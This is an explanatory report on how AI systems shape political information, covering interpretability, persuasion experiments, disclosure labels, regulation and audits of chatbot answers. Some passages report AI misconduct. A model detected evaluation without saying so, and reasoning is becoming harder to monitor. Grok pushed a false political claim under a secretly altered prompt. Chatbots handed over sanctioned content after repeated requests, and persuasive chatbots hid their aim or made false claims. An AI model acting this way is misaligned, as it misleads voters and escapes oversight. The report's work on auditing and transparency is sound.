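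The risk is greatest when a public figure gets a fact wrong, because the false statement is itself news. If a minister's report wrongly says that a vaccine is dangerous, voters need to know about the claim. A summary that says only that "the report discusses vaccine safety" protects the minister. Telling a model to stick to the source usually helped, but it made 5 of 15 models worse. Telling Gemma-3 12B not to add opinions also removed the separate disclaimers that had openly disputed a claim after the summary reported it. Newsrooms would do better to ask for such a disclaimer and have an editor compare the summary's main claim with the source's own conclusion. The study didn't include the newest models, so their rates may differ.

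### Looking for causes without asking the model

Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Other ways of finding out why a model gave its answer don't depend on the model's own account.

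The most familiar method is to highlight the parts of the input that influenced the answer. Software removes or hides one part at a time and measures how much the output changes. For the congestion answer, a company could remove each retrieved page in turn and show readers which pages changed the answer. A resident could then learn that the 15% came from the transport department, not an independent study.

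However, removing one part at a time can mislead. If two pages both contain the 15%, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both seem unimportant. The software would have to remove both together to show that they matter, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the computation required already limits the use of such methods on large models. A model may also answer from what it learned in training, and some models still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

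Residents can do a rough version of this test by asking the same question in new chats and changing one detail. They need to repeat each version several times because answers vary by chance. If the assistant answers "yes" 70% of the time, two identical questions will get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so one changed answer is little evidence that the detail mattered. If it answers "yes" in nine of ten chats with neutral wording, but in only two of ten when the resident claims to own a shop, the claim very probably made the difference. The test takes no technical skill, but it can't show the effect of things the resident can't change, such as the system prompt.

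Another approach is to trace an output to the training text, most simply by searching for passages that match the model's wording. A match could show a journalist that the assistant's description of the charge repeats a campaign group's press release. It wouldn't prove that the model learned the phrase there, since the same words may appear on hundreds of pages. The search can also miss a source, because a model can repeat an idea without repeating the words. Outsiders can use this method only on models whose developers have published their training data.

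The newest approach translates a model's internal activity into words. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which no person can read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the original, which pushes the first copy to put useful information into the description.

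These descriptions can include information missing from the model's answer. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model had detected it was being evaluated in cases where it never wrote this. They also revealed user traits the model had inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. An auditor could use the descriptions to investigate whether the assistant had inferred that the resident was a driver or a shopkeeper before it answered, then change the contextual clues to see whether the answer changed.

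The second step is essential because describing an activation doesn't show that it caused the answer. An activation may encode the fact that someone owns a shop without affecting the model's answer. The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training doesn't explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful, only for helping to rebuild the numbers, and they used independent methods to confirm their audit findings.

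Lindsey writes that as models do more reasoning they don't write out, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect activations directly. The same update says that the team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could help sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The public therefore shouldn't expect a complete account of why a chatbot gave a particular answer any time soon.

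Anyone can try the translations on Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for examining the inside of AI models. It works with open models, whose activations outsiders can read. Findings about an open model may not hold for the assistant a resident uses. If that assistant runs on a closed model, only the company can read its activations. A newspaper that wanted to know why the assistant said "yes" to the congestion charge would have to rely on the company's own findings or persuade it to let an independent auditor inspect the model.

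## What do labels on AI-made political messages achieve?

A campaign can easily disclose that AI wrote a message, even though it can't explain why its model produced one sentence rather than another. In experiments, that disclosure has hardly changed how much political arguments persuade people. In one recent experiment, however, showing people the instructions the AI was following halved its influence.

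### Naming the author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it, but neither label significantly changed how much the messages moved people's support.

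The difference between the AI label and no label was about 0.1 points, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way, so any real effect must be small. The labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. But Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in GPT-4o's drafts, so the messages contained no known falsehoods that a label could protect readers from. They also chose topics on which few people have firm views. Because everyone read a message, some of the 9.74-point change may come from asking people the same question twice.

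Readers can reasonably ignore who wrote an argument. If a message says that college athletes earn money for their universities and deserve a share of it, readers can weigh that claim without knowing who made it. The author matters more when readers have to take a claim on trust, such as a figure they can't check. Even then, knowing that AI wrote the message only helps if readers know how often AI gets such figures wrong.

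An AI label on a leaflet about the congestion charge would also leave out most of what a resident might want to know, including who paid for the leaflet, whether the neighbours received a different version, and whether the 15% figure is sound.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Chatbots persuade people more than written messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of about nine minutes, and rated it again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues and moved people's ratings by an average of 9.4 points, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and over a third of the conversation's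 effect remained a month later.

The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

The researchers then used software to check 466,769 of the models' claims. The software's ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

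| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking whichever of 12 draft replies software predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Combining the most persuasive settings, compared with the average | +6.5 points | −13.7 points |

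An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which about one was inaccurate. With the most persuasive settings, the average was 22.1 claims, of which between six and seven were inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models probably make false claims because they run short of good facts when pushed to supply many.

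Similar problems appear with real candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and found that this persuaded voters more than video advertisements usually do. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that the chatbots' factual claims were less reliable when the chatbots argued for right-wing positions. If so, two campaigns that told their chatbots to be truthful could still mislead voters to different degrees.

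People are bad at noticing false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the share of false claims in a conversation and whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The chatbots were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, mainly because they could write much more in the same time. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human speed and message length, they did no better than the debaters, who by then had trained against them.

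### Will voters have these conversations?

These experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few would do unprompted. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, one group's assistant began to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Another group used a normal assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

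The hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Hidden persuasion had such a small effect partly because the assistant never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics.

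The 21 points come from a survey taken right after the conversation. When Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months later in a 2026 study, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations just before a vote, if it could get people to start them. That gives regulators an opportunity, because a notice can appear before such a conversation begins.

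### Disclosing the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what a notice on an AI chatbot should contain. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Its instructions were to use facts and hide its aim. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card and a banner with the EU's label for AI-generated content. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

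| | No notice | AI label | AI label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

The AI label failed because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot (98% or 99% in every group). The researchers had also told everyone that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so knowing that an interested party was behind it didn't protect people much either. Reading the chatbot's instructions did protect them, although the experiment can't show whether the aim, the method or the order to conceal mattered most.

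The result has limits as a model for regulation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people are easy to persuade, and they warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. A campaign could also publish false instructions, so someone would have to audit them. Most importantly, the experiment measured how much people's views changed but did not test whether they became better at rejecting false claims. The same notice might halve the effect of an honest chatbot that explains how to vote by post.

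People who read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it, while the AI label alone had neither effect. Campaigns are therefore unlikely to disclose the instructions voluntarily.

### Labels for pictures

Labels have more effect on pictures, probably because people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. The experiments compared labels about how the image was made with labels warning that it might mislead.

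In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. "AI-generated" alone didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to share the post in either experiment.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. But platforms also label AI images that illustrate true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels reduced belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works* found no effect of labels on whether people thought political images were truthful, so the size of this problem is uncertain. A warning that content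 may mislead avoids the problem in principle, but someone must first judge the claim, which takes far longer than detecting AI.

Labelling some pictures as AI-made can make unlabelled ones seem more genuine, just as warnings on disputed content can for content without them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly political, half with real photographs and half with AI images. For two of the three groups, they labelled three of the six AI images. The labels made those images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences* found the same kind of effect, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of it.

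If these effects simply added up, labelling would do more harm than good once people saw more than five unlabelled fakes for every labelled one. The harm per picture would probably shrink if labels were that rare, so the true threshold may be higher. Even so, a platform should know what share of fakes it catches before it starts labelling them.

### The EU's rules on political advertising

EU law already requires political advertising to disclose much of what an AI label omits. Most of Regulation 2024/900 has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers advertising by or for political actors, and other advertising designed to influence a vote or a law, whether or not anyone used AI.

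Each advertisement must carry a label identifying it as political and naming the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and the vote or law it concerns. The label must also disclose any targeting. It has to include or lead to a longer transparency notice, which covers:

- contact details for the sponsor, and for whoever paid if that is someone else
- the amount spent, and whether the money was public or private and came from inside or outside the EU
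- the dates on which the advertisement runs
- how to report an advertisement that may break the rules
- for targeted advertisements, which groups the sponsor chose, what kinds of personal data it used, and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the advertisement

Online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it from the people concerned, with their explicit consent to its use for political advertising. The notice covers AI's role in choosing the audience but not its role in writing the text, which falls under the AI Act's separate rules on deepfakes and unreviewed text.

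In response to the EU's regulation on political advertising, Google announced in November 2024, and Meta in July 2025, that they would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect. Both cited operational difficulties and legal uncertainty. Parties can still post on these companies' platforms without paying for promotion. For people who get their political news there, the regulation has mostly led to fewer advertisements rather than better explanations of them. New and small campaigns probably lost the most, because they have fewer followers to reach without paying.

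### A notice for one advertisement

Suppose the city holds a referendum on the congestion charge. An invented group, the Free Roads Alliance, advertises on the local newspaper's website: "The charge will cost commuters €1,100 a year and cut traffic by just 3%. Vote no." A language model wrote the text, and the newspaper shows the ad only to car owners outside the zone. A full notice on the ad could read as follows:

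| Text of the notice | Does Regulation 2024/900 require it? | Does the evidence suggest it matters? |
|---|---|---|
| "Political advertisement about the referendum on 14 June." | Yes | Not tested in these experiments |
| "Paid for by the Free Roads Alliance, which the car-park company CityPark controls. Contact us here." | Yes | Not tested |
| "Cost: €4,000, from private sources in the EU. Runs from 1 to 13 June." | Yes | Not tested |
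| "You told this website that you own a car and live outside the zone, and agreed to political advertising based on this. No AI system chose the audience." | Yes | Only slightly, since tailoring added about 0.4 points |
| "A language model wrote the text." | No | Hardly, for written arguments |
| "We instructed it to win over car owners and leave out the benefits of the charge." | No | Yes, in conversations with a chatbot |
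| "The €1,100 assumes a €5 charge on 220 days. The 3% is the lowest of four forecasts. The city's own forecast is 15%." | No | Probably, since people rarely notice false claims |
| "Report a problem with this advertisement here." | Yes | Not tested |

The regulation requires neither of the two lines best supported by evidence. The line about instructions would probably have less effect here than it did in the chatbot experiment, because everyone knows an advertisement is trying to persuade them. It would still alert readers that the text leaves something out.

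The line about the forecasts would help a voter most, but it is the least likely to appear. The 3% is a real figure, so a fact-checker who only looked it up would approve it. No sponsor would volunteer that it had picked the lowest of four forecasts, and a regulator that required such context would have to decide which forecasts should be mentioned. Rival campaigns and journalists are better placed to supply this context, if they can see the advertisement. The targeting line matters more to them than one would expect from the 0.4 points, because they can learn from it that other residents may be seeing something else.

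A label that hasn't been tested may still be useful. Readers who know that a car-park company is behind the advertisement have a good reason to look for what the advertisement omits.

### Election deepfakes in the United States

American states have mostly regulated deception rather than AI use in general. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that 26 states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it. Nearly all these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, such as a realistic fake of a candidate saying something they never said. Most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. The Free Roads Alliance's advertisement would need no label under such laws because it doesn't fake anything. In October 2026, Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed a federal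 requirement to label simulated or altered video and audio of candidates.

Campaigns almost never disclose ordinary AI use when they have no duty to. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates' campaigns between 2023 and 2025. The detector Pangram flagged 7.6% of the text samples as wholly or partly AI-written, but a search of the campaign websites found only one AI notice. It read "this website contains content created with artificial intelligence" and didn't specify which content.

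The researchers also checked 505 X posts whose images a second detector had flagged, and found no labels. This is weaker evidence, because some of these images may be genuine. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-made, the detector wrongly flagged about 10% of the genuine ones. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' images, so all of those flags could be mistakes.

Courts have limited what states can require. California's law AB 2839 banned materially deceptive election content and required a label on parody. Christopher Kohls challenged it after making a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. In October 2024 a federal judge suspended most of the law, partly because a label in the required type size would have filled Kohls's whole screen. In August 2025 the judge struck the law down for violating the First Amendment. The judge also struck down a companion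 law that made large platforms block or label such content, because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. Minnesota bans deepfakes before elections outright. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to suspend that ban, but it didn't decide whether the ban is constitutional.

Critics object that these laws let the government decide which political speech is deceptive, and that opponents can answer a fake with their own speech. Rules that require naming sponsors have stronger legal support. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld requirements to disclose who paid for an election advertisement. A state that wants voters to be better informed may therefore find it easier to require the sponsor's name than an AI label.

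### A right to know

The best argument for AI labels is that people can reasonably want to know whether a person wrote to them, even if knowing doesn't change their opinion, just as shoppers can want a list of ingredients in food they would buy anyway. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of those who saw no label thought a human had written GPT-4o's message, while most of those who saw the AI label correctly thought an AI had. They were no less persuaded, but they could use that knowledge to decide, for example, whether to write back to a campaign or what to think of its candidate.

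A label that informs people without changing their opinions is fair to both sides of a debate. If AI labels made every argument less convincing, they would penalise campaigns that can't afford writers, whether or not their arguments were sound. Labels could also let journalists and researchers count AI-written advertisements directly instead of relying on detectors that make mistakes.

This argument is weaker for pictures, where a label can make a true post less credible. It also supports disclosing more than the use of AI, because a voter with a right to know that a machine wrote a message has at least as strong a claim to know who paid for it and what they told the machine to do.

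## How can the public find out what shapes a chatbot's political answers?

Campaigns give chatbots instructions that voters can't see. The companies behind general-purpose assistants also steer them, and some publish part of how they do it. Outsiders can't check whether what the companies publish is accurate or how much it leaves out. Much of what the public knows about chatbots' political answers therefore comes from researchers who ask chatbots many questions and compare the answers.

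### Six layers

At least six things can influence an assistant's answer on a contested subject. For the question about the congestion charge, they might work like this:

| Layer | Possible effect on the answer | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model repeats arguments it met often, such as a motoring group's | Usually a summary in the model's documentation |
| Preference training | The model gives both sides because raters preferred such answers | The company's general aims, rarely the examples it used |
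| Behaviour rules | The model avoids telling people how to vote | The full text, if the company publishes it |
| System prompt | The model opens with a flat "yes" because the prompt asks for short answers | The text, if the company publishes it, but no proof that this version is in use |
| Search and choice of sources | The 15% comes from the transport department, whose page came up first | The links in the answer, but not why the system preferred those pages |
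| The user's history | The model dwells on shops because it remembers that the user owns one | Often your own saved memories, but nobody else's |

The user's history is probably the hardest layer to study, because everyone's is different. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that a team co-led by Adam Berinsky of MIT thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Berinsky still warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

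Some of this variation is deliberate. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's rules now cover how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what a person wants. This is helpful for recommending a restaurant, but before a referendum it could mean that two neighbours get different accounts of the same charge without either of them knowing.

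### Grok's unauthorised instructions

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, spread false information about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed because the statements were unrelated to their questions. xAI then announced that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. The company admitted in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

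Grok replied that its prompt included an instruction to accept the genocide story as real and work it into unrelated answers. This fits what users saw, but a chatbot can invent such an explanation, and xAI did not disclose who had changed the prompt or exactly how.

It was the second incident of the year. In February, Grok had briefly filtered out sources that accused Donald Trump and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that time as well (The Decoder, 2025).

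After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team and stricter checks on employees, because whoever changed the prompt had bypassed the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

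xAI's decision to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub was an improvement. GitHub keeps dated versions, so a journalist can see when a published instruction appeared and compare that date with a change in Grok's answers. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the prompts told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", and that xAI and Anthropic were then among the few major AI companies to make their prompts public.

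But the text on GitHub is only a copy, and an employee who can get around a review to change the live prompt could presumably leave the copy unchanged. The prompts also don't show how Grok was trained or how it chooses its sources. When Grok later questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was the cause.

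Users caught the May instruction because it was clumsy. If the prompt had told Grok to mention the ring road whenever someone asked about a congestion charge, each answer would have looked reasonable. Only someone who compared many answers or read the live prompt would have had much chance of noticing the instruction.

### Published rules of behaviour

A company can change a system prompt in minutes, whereas a behaviour document sets out what it wants from its models over a longer period. The best-known is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version supported what OpenAI called intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

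On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

The document also explains whose instructions take priority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. A resident who uses the assistant on a local newspaper's website can learn from this that the newspaper may have added its own instructions, which OpenAI's document won't contain.

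Published rules help the public tell a mistake from a policy. If a company has promised honesty about uncertainty and its assistant presents the 15% as a fact, a critic can hold the company to its own standard. But broad values like honesty rarely determine how an assistant should answer a political question. An honest answer about the congestion charge could start with the fall in traffic or with the cost to people who drive to low-paid jobs.

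In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. Voters would most like to know the rule in those cases.

### Testing for political even-handedness

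Companies can also test whether their models treat political views equally. One common method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in their political stance.

Suppose a company writes 500 pairs of prompts, such as "make the best case for the congestion charge" and "make the best case against it". A grader, often another AI model, compares the two replies for quality, length, caveats and refusals. If the grader finds equal treatment in 470 pairs, the company can report a score of 94%.

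The score doesn't show which way the other 30 pairs lean. If 15 favour the left and 15 the right, the model is a little erratic. If 29 favour the same side, it has a consistent bias on some topics, yet the score is still 94%. The company also picks the topics, and an AI grader may share the bias it is supposed to detect.

Many political questions have no opposing version to use in a paired test. "Would a congestion charge cut traffic?" is a request for evidence, and a model could pass every paired test while taking its evidence from one side's websites. Equal treatment is also the wrong goal when one of the claims is false, such as a wrong election date. A company that wants outsiders to rely on its score should publish the prompts, replies and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test and add their own topics.

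### What the US government asks for

American federal agencies can now request much of this material before they buy a language model. An executive order of July 2025 requires the models they buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgements into their output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order.

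Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report output that breaks the two principles

Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests, including those that use paired prompts. Vought suggests that agencies may need this fuller documentation for chatbots that serve the public, but advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter to its buyers in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

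The optional list covers more of the six layers than most companies disclose voluntarily. But the information goes to the purchasing agency, and the memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish it. A journalist could request it under freedom of information law, though companies can object that it contains trade secrets.

The list also omits changes a company made to comply with US federal rules, although agencies may ask about changes made to comply with any other government's rules. A voter would have at least as much reason to ask about changes made to satisfy the federal government, especially when that government decides what counts as neutral.

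The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has drafted a policy under which it could treat a company as deceptive for distorting its AI's output for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC, 2026). The draft was open for comment until 31 July 2026. Reed Smith, a law firm, quotes wording that covers steering output towards "unexpected objectives" without an adequate disclaimer.

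Like the executive order, the draft treats hidden steering as worse than open steering. This gives companies a reason to disclose, but a vague disclaimer might be enough to protect them. The draft also requires officials to decide which objectives are ideological, and the FTC has already said that Colorado's AI law appears to force the state's own ideology on AI companies.

### Which outlets do chatbots choose?

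Outsiders can study which sources a chatbot cites without the company's help, because the sources appear in its answers. The Media and Journalism Research Center did this for Hungary in its *AI Information Map* (August 2026). The center asked the free versions of ten assistants 20 questions about the media, politics, the economy, society and local life, in English and Hungarian, using thousands of phrasings. It archived about 320,000 answers and coded the sources in a sample of 400 runs.

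No source dominated overall. EU institutions supplied 4.7% of the citations, Reuters 3.7% and Wikipedia 2.7%, followed by the Hungarian news site Telex with 2.4%. The assistants differed far more from one another:

| Assistant | Most-cited source | Its share of citations | Judgements about outlets that came with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | EU institutions | 16.2% | 0% |
| Meta AI | Reuters | 13.0% | 14.4% |
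| Copilot | EU institutions | 10.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemini | Google's own sites | 5.4% | 41.4% |
| Claude | Wikipedia | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Google AI Overviews | Telex | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek | LinkedIn | 3.1% | 28.6% |

The citations also varied with the language of the question. Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of citations when the researchers asked in Hungarian and 3.7% when they asked in English. On political questions in Hungarian, 3.4% of citations went to the website of Tisza, the party that won the April 2026 election. Readers might want to know when an answer about politics draws on a party's own pages.

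The last column of the table covers cases where an assistant recommended an outlet or warned against it. Overall, 34.9% of recommendations came with a reference, but only 15.5% of accusations of disinformation did. Nearly all the warnings concerned outlets aligned with the government of Viktor Orbán, which lost power in that election. MJRC can't tell whether this reflects the state of the Hungarian media or the models' own assumptions. Many of the warnings describe ownership and editorial control that have since begun to change.

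Assistants also cited outlets that they warned readers about. Seven of the ten warned about the news site Index.hu, which was still the tenth most-cited source. The warnings appeared mostly when someone asked which outlets to trust, while the citations appeared in answers to ordinary questions, so a reader would usually see one without the other.

In the Hungarian study, ChatGPT relied on official institutions more than any other assistant did. The study doesn't assess whether the answers were accurate or balanced, and its results may not hold elsewhere. EU DisinfoLab describes a German study in which researchers sent 675 queries to five AI systems. In that study, ChatGPT relied mainly on journalism, while Claude and Gemini relied more on government and civil society. The difference in ChatGPT's sources could come from the country, the questions or a change in the product between the two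 studies, and no company has published enough for outsiders to tell which.

### Sanctioned Russian outlets

The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused.

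The chatbots didn't consistently mention the sanctions. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), some produced full summaries even after coming across pages that said the outlets were sanctioned. OpenAI told RSF it took the findings seriously and would look at them more closely. RSF wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and to open proceedings against the other companies.

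RSF asked for this material by name, so its test shows that the blocks are weak, but not how often people come across Russian propaganda without looking for it. The German study is more informative about that because its questions were about topics in the news. In that study, Claude sometimes referred to Kremlin-linked sites. In Hungary, the Russian state agency TASS accounted for 1.6% of DeepSeek's citations.

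There are good reasons to let people read what RT publishes, such as to study or rebut it. A chatbot could do this while stating each time who runs RT and that it is under EU sanctions. The law may require more than a notice, but a notice would at least give readers who don't recognise the name the most important fact about the source.

### Answers about voting

Questions about how to vote are easier to audit than questions about policy, because they mostly have correct answers. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, tested six models on election rules in ten American states and compared the answers with official sources (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026).

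In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3. In Spanish, only 55% of the answers were accurate and complete, and every model did worse than in English.

GPT-5.5 did best in English with 89%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 of these questions in English, once each, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance. The researchers also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where models are more likely to fail.

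The models were much better at rejecting false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions about topics like voting machines or non-citizen voters, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

The audit also found a pattern that no single user would have noticed. Only Meta's Muse Spark tended to cite social media, mostly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta also owns. This didn't make its answers less accurate. But this pattern and Gemini's tendency to favor Google's sites in Hungary suggest that a company's other businesses may influence which sources its assistant shows.

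Other audits report much higher failure rates, partly because they count failures differently. Forum AI, led by the former Meta news executive Campbell Brown, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 36% is easier to interpret, because the 90% depends heavily on what Forum AI counted as bias or a poor source.

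According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Anthropic responded that it would welcome the chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. Asking to see the data is fair, and outsiders could also ask Anthropic for the data behind its claim about Claude.

An assistant that isn't sure of a voting rule can refer people to the election office. In the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. This would be one of the easier faults to fix, since each state has an official election website.

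### Working out which layer is responsible

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers lean one way, but any of the six layers could be the cause. Researchers can narrow down the cause by removing one layer at a time. They can open a new account to exclude the user's history, switch off web search, or query the model through the company's programming interface, which often leaves out the system prompt that the consumer app uses.

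Suppose a newspaper asks "Should I vote for the congestion charge?" 200 times in each of four set-ups and counts the answers that lean towards yes. The results are invented:

| Set-up | Answers leaning towards yes |
|---|---|
| App, with a shop owner's saved history | 78% |
| App, new account | 80% |
| Programming interface, with search | 55% |
| Programming interface, without search | 54% |

With 200 answers each, differences of up to about nine points could be due to chance. History and search therefore seem to matter little here, while something in the app raises the share by about 25 points. The newspaper would first have to make sure that the app and the interface use the same version of the model. If they do, the system prompt would be the most likely cause, and the newspaper could ask the company a precise question about it.

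Many published audits also have this weakness. de la Fuente and colleagues used programming interfaces for five of their six models, and they warn that voters may see different answers in the apps. They had to type every question by hand for the sixth, Muse Spark, because Meta offered no comparable access.

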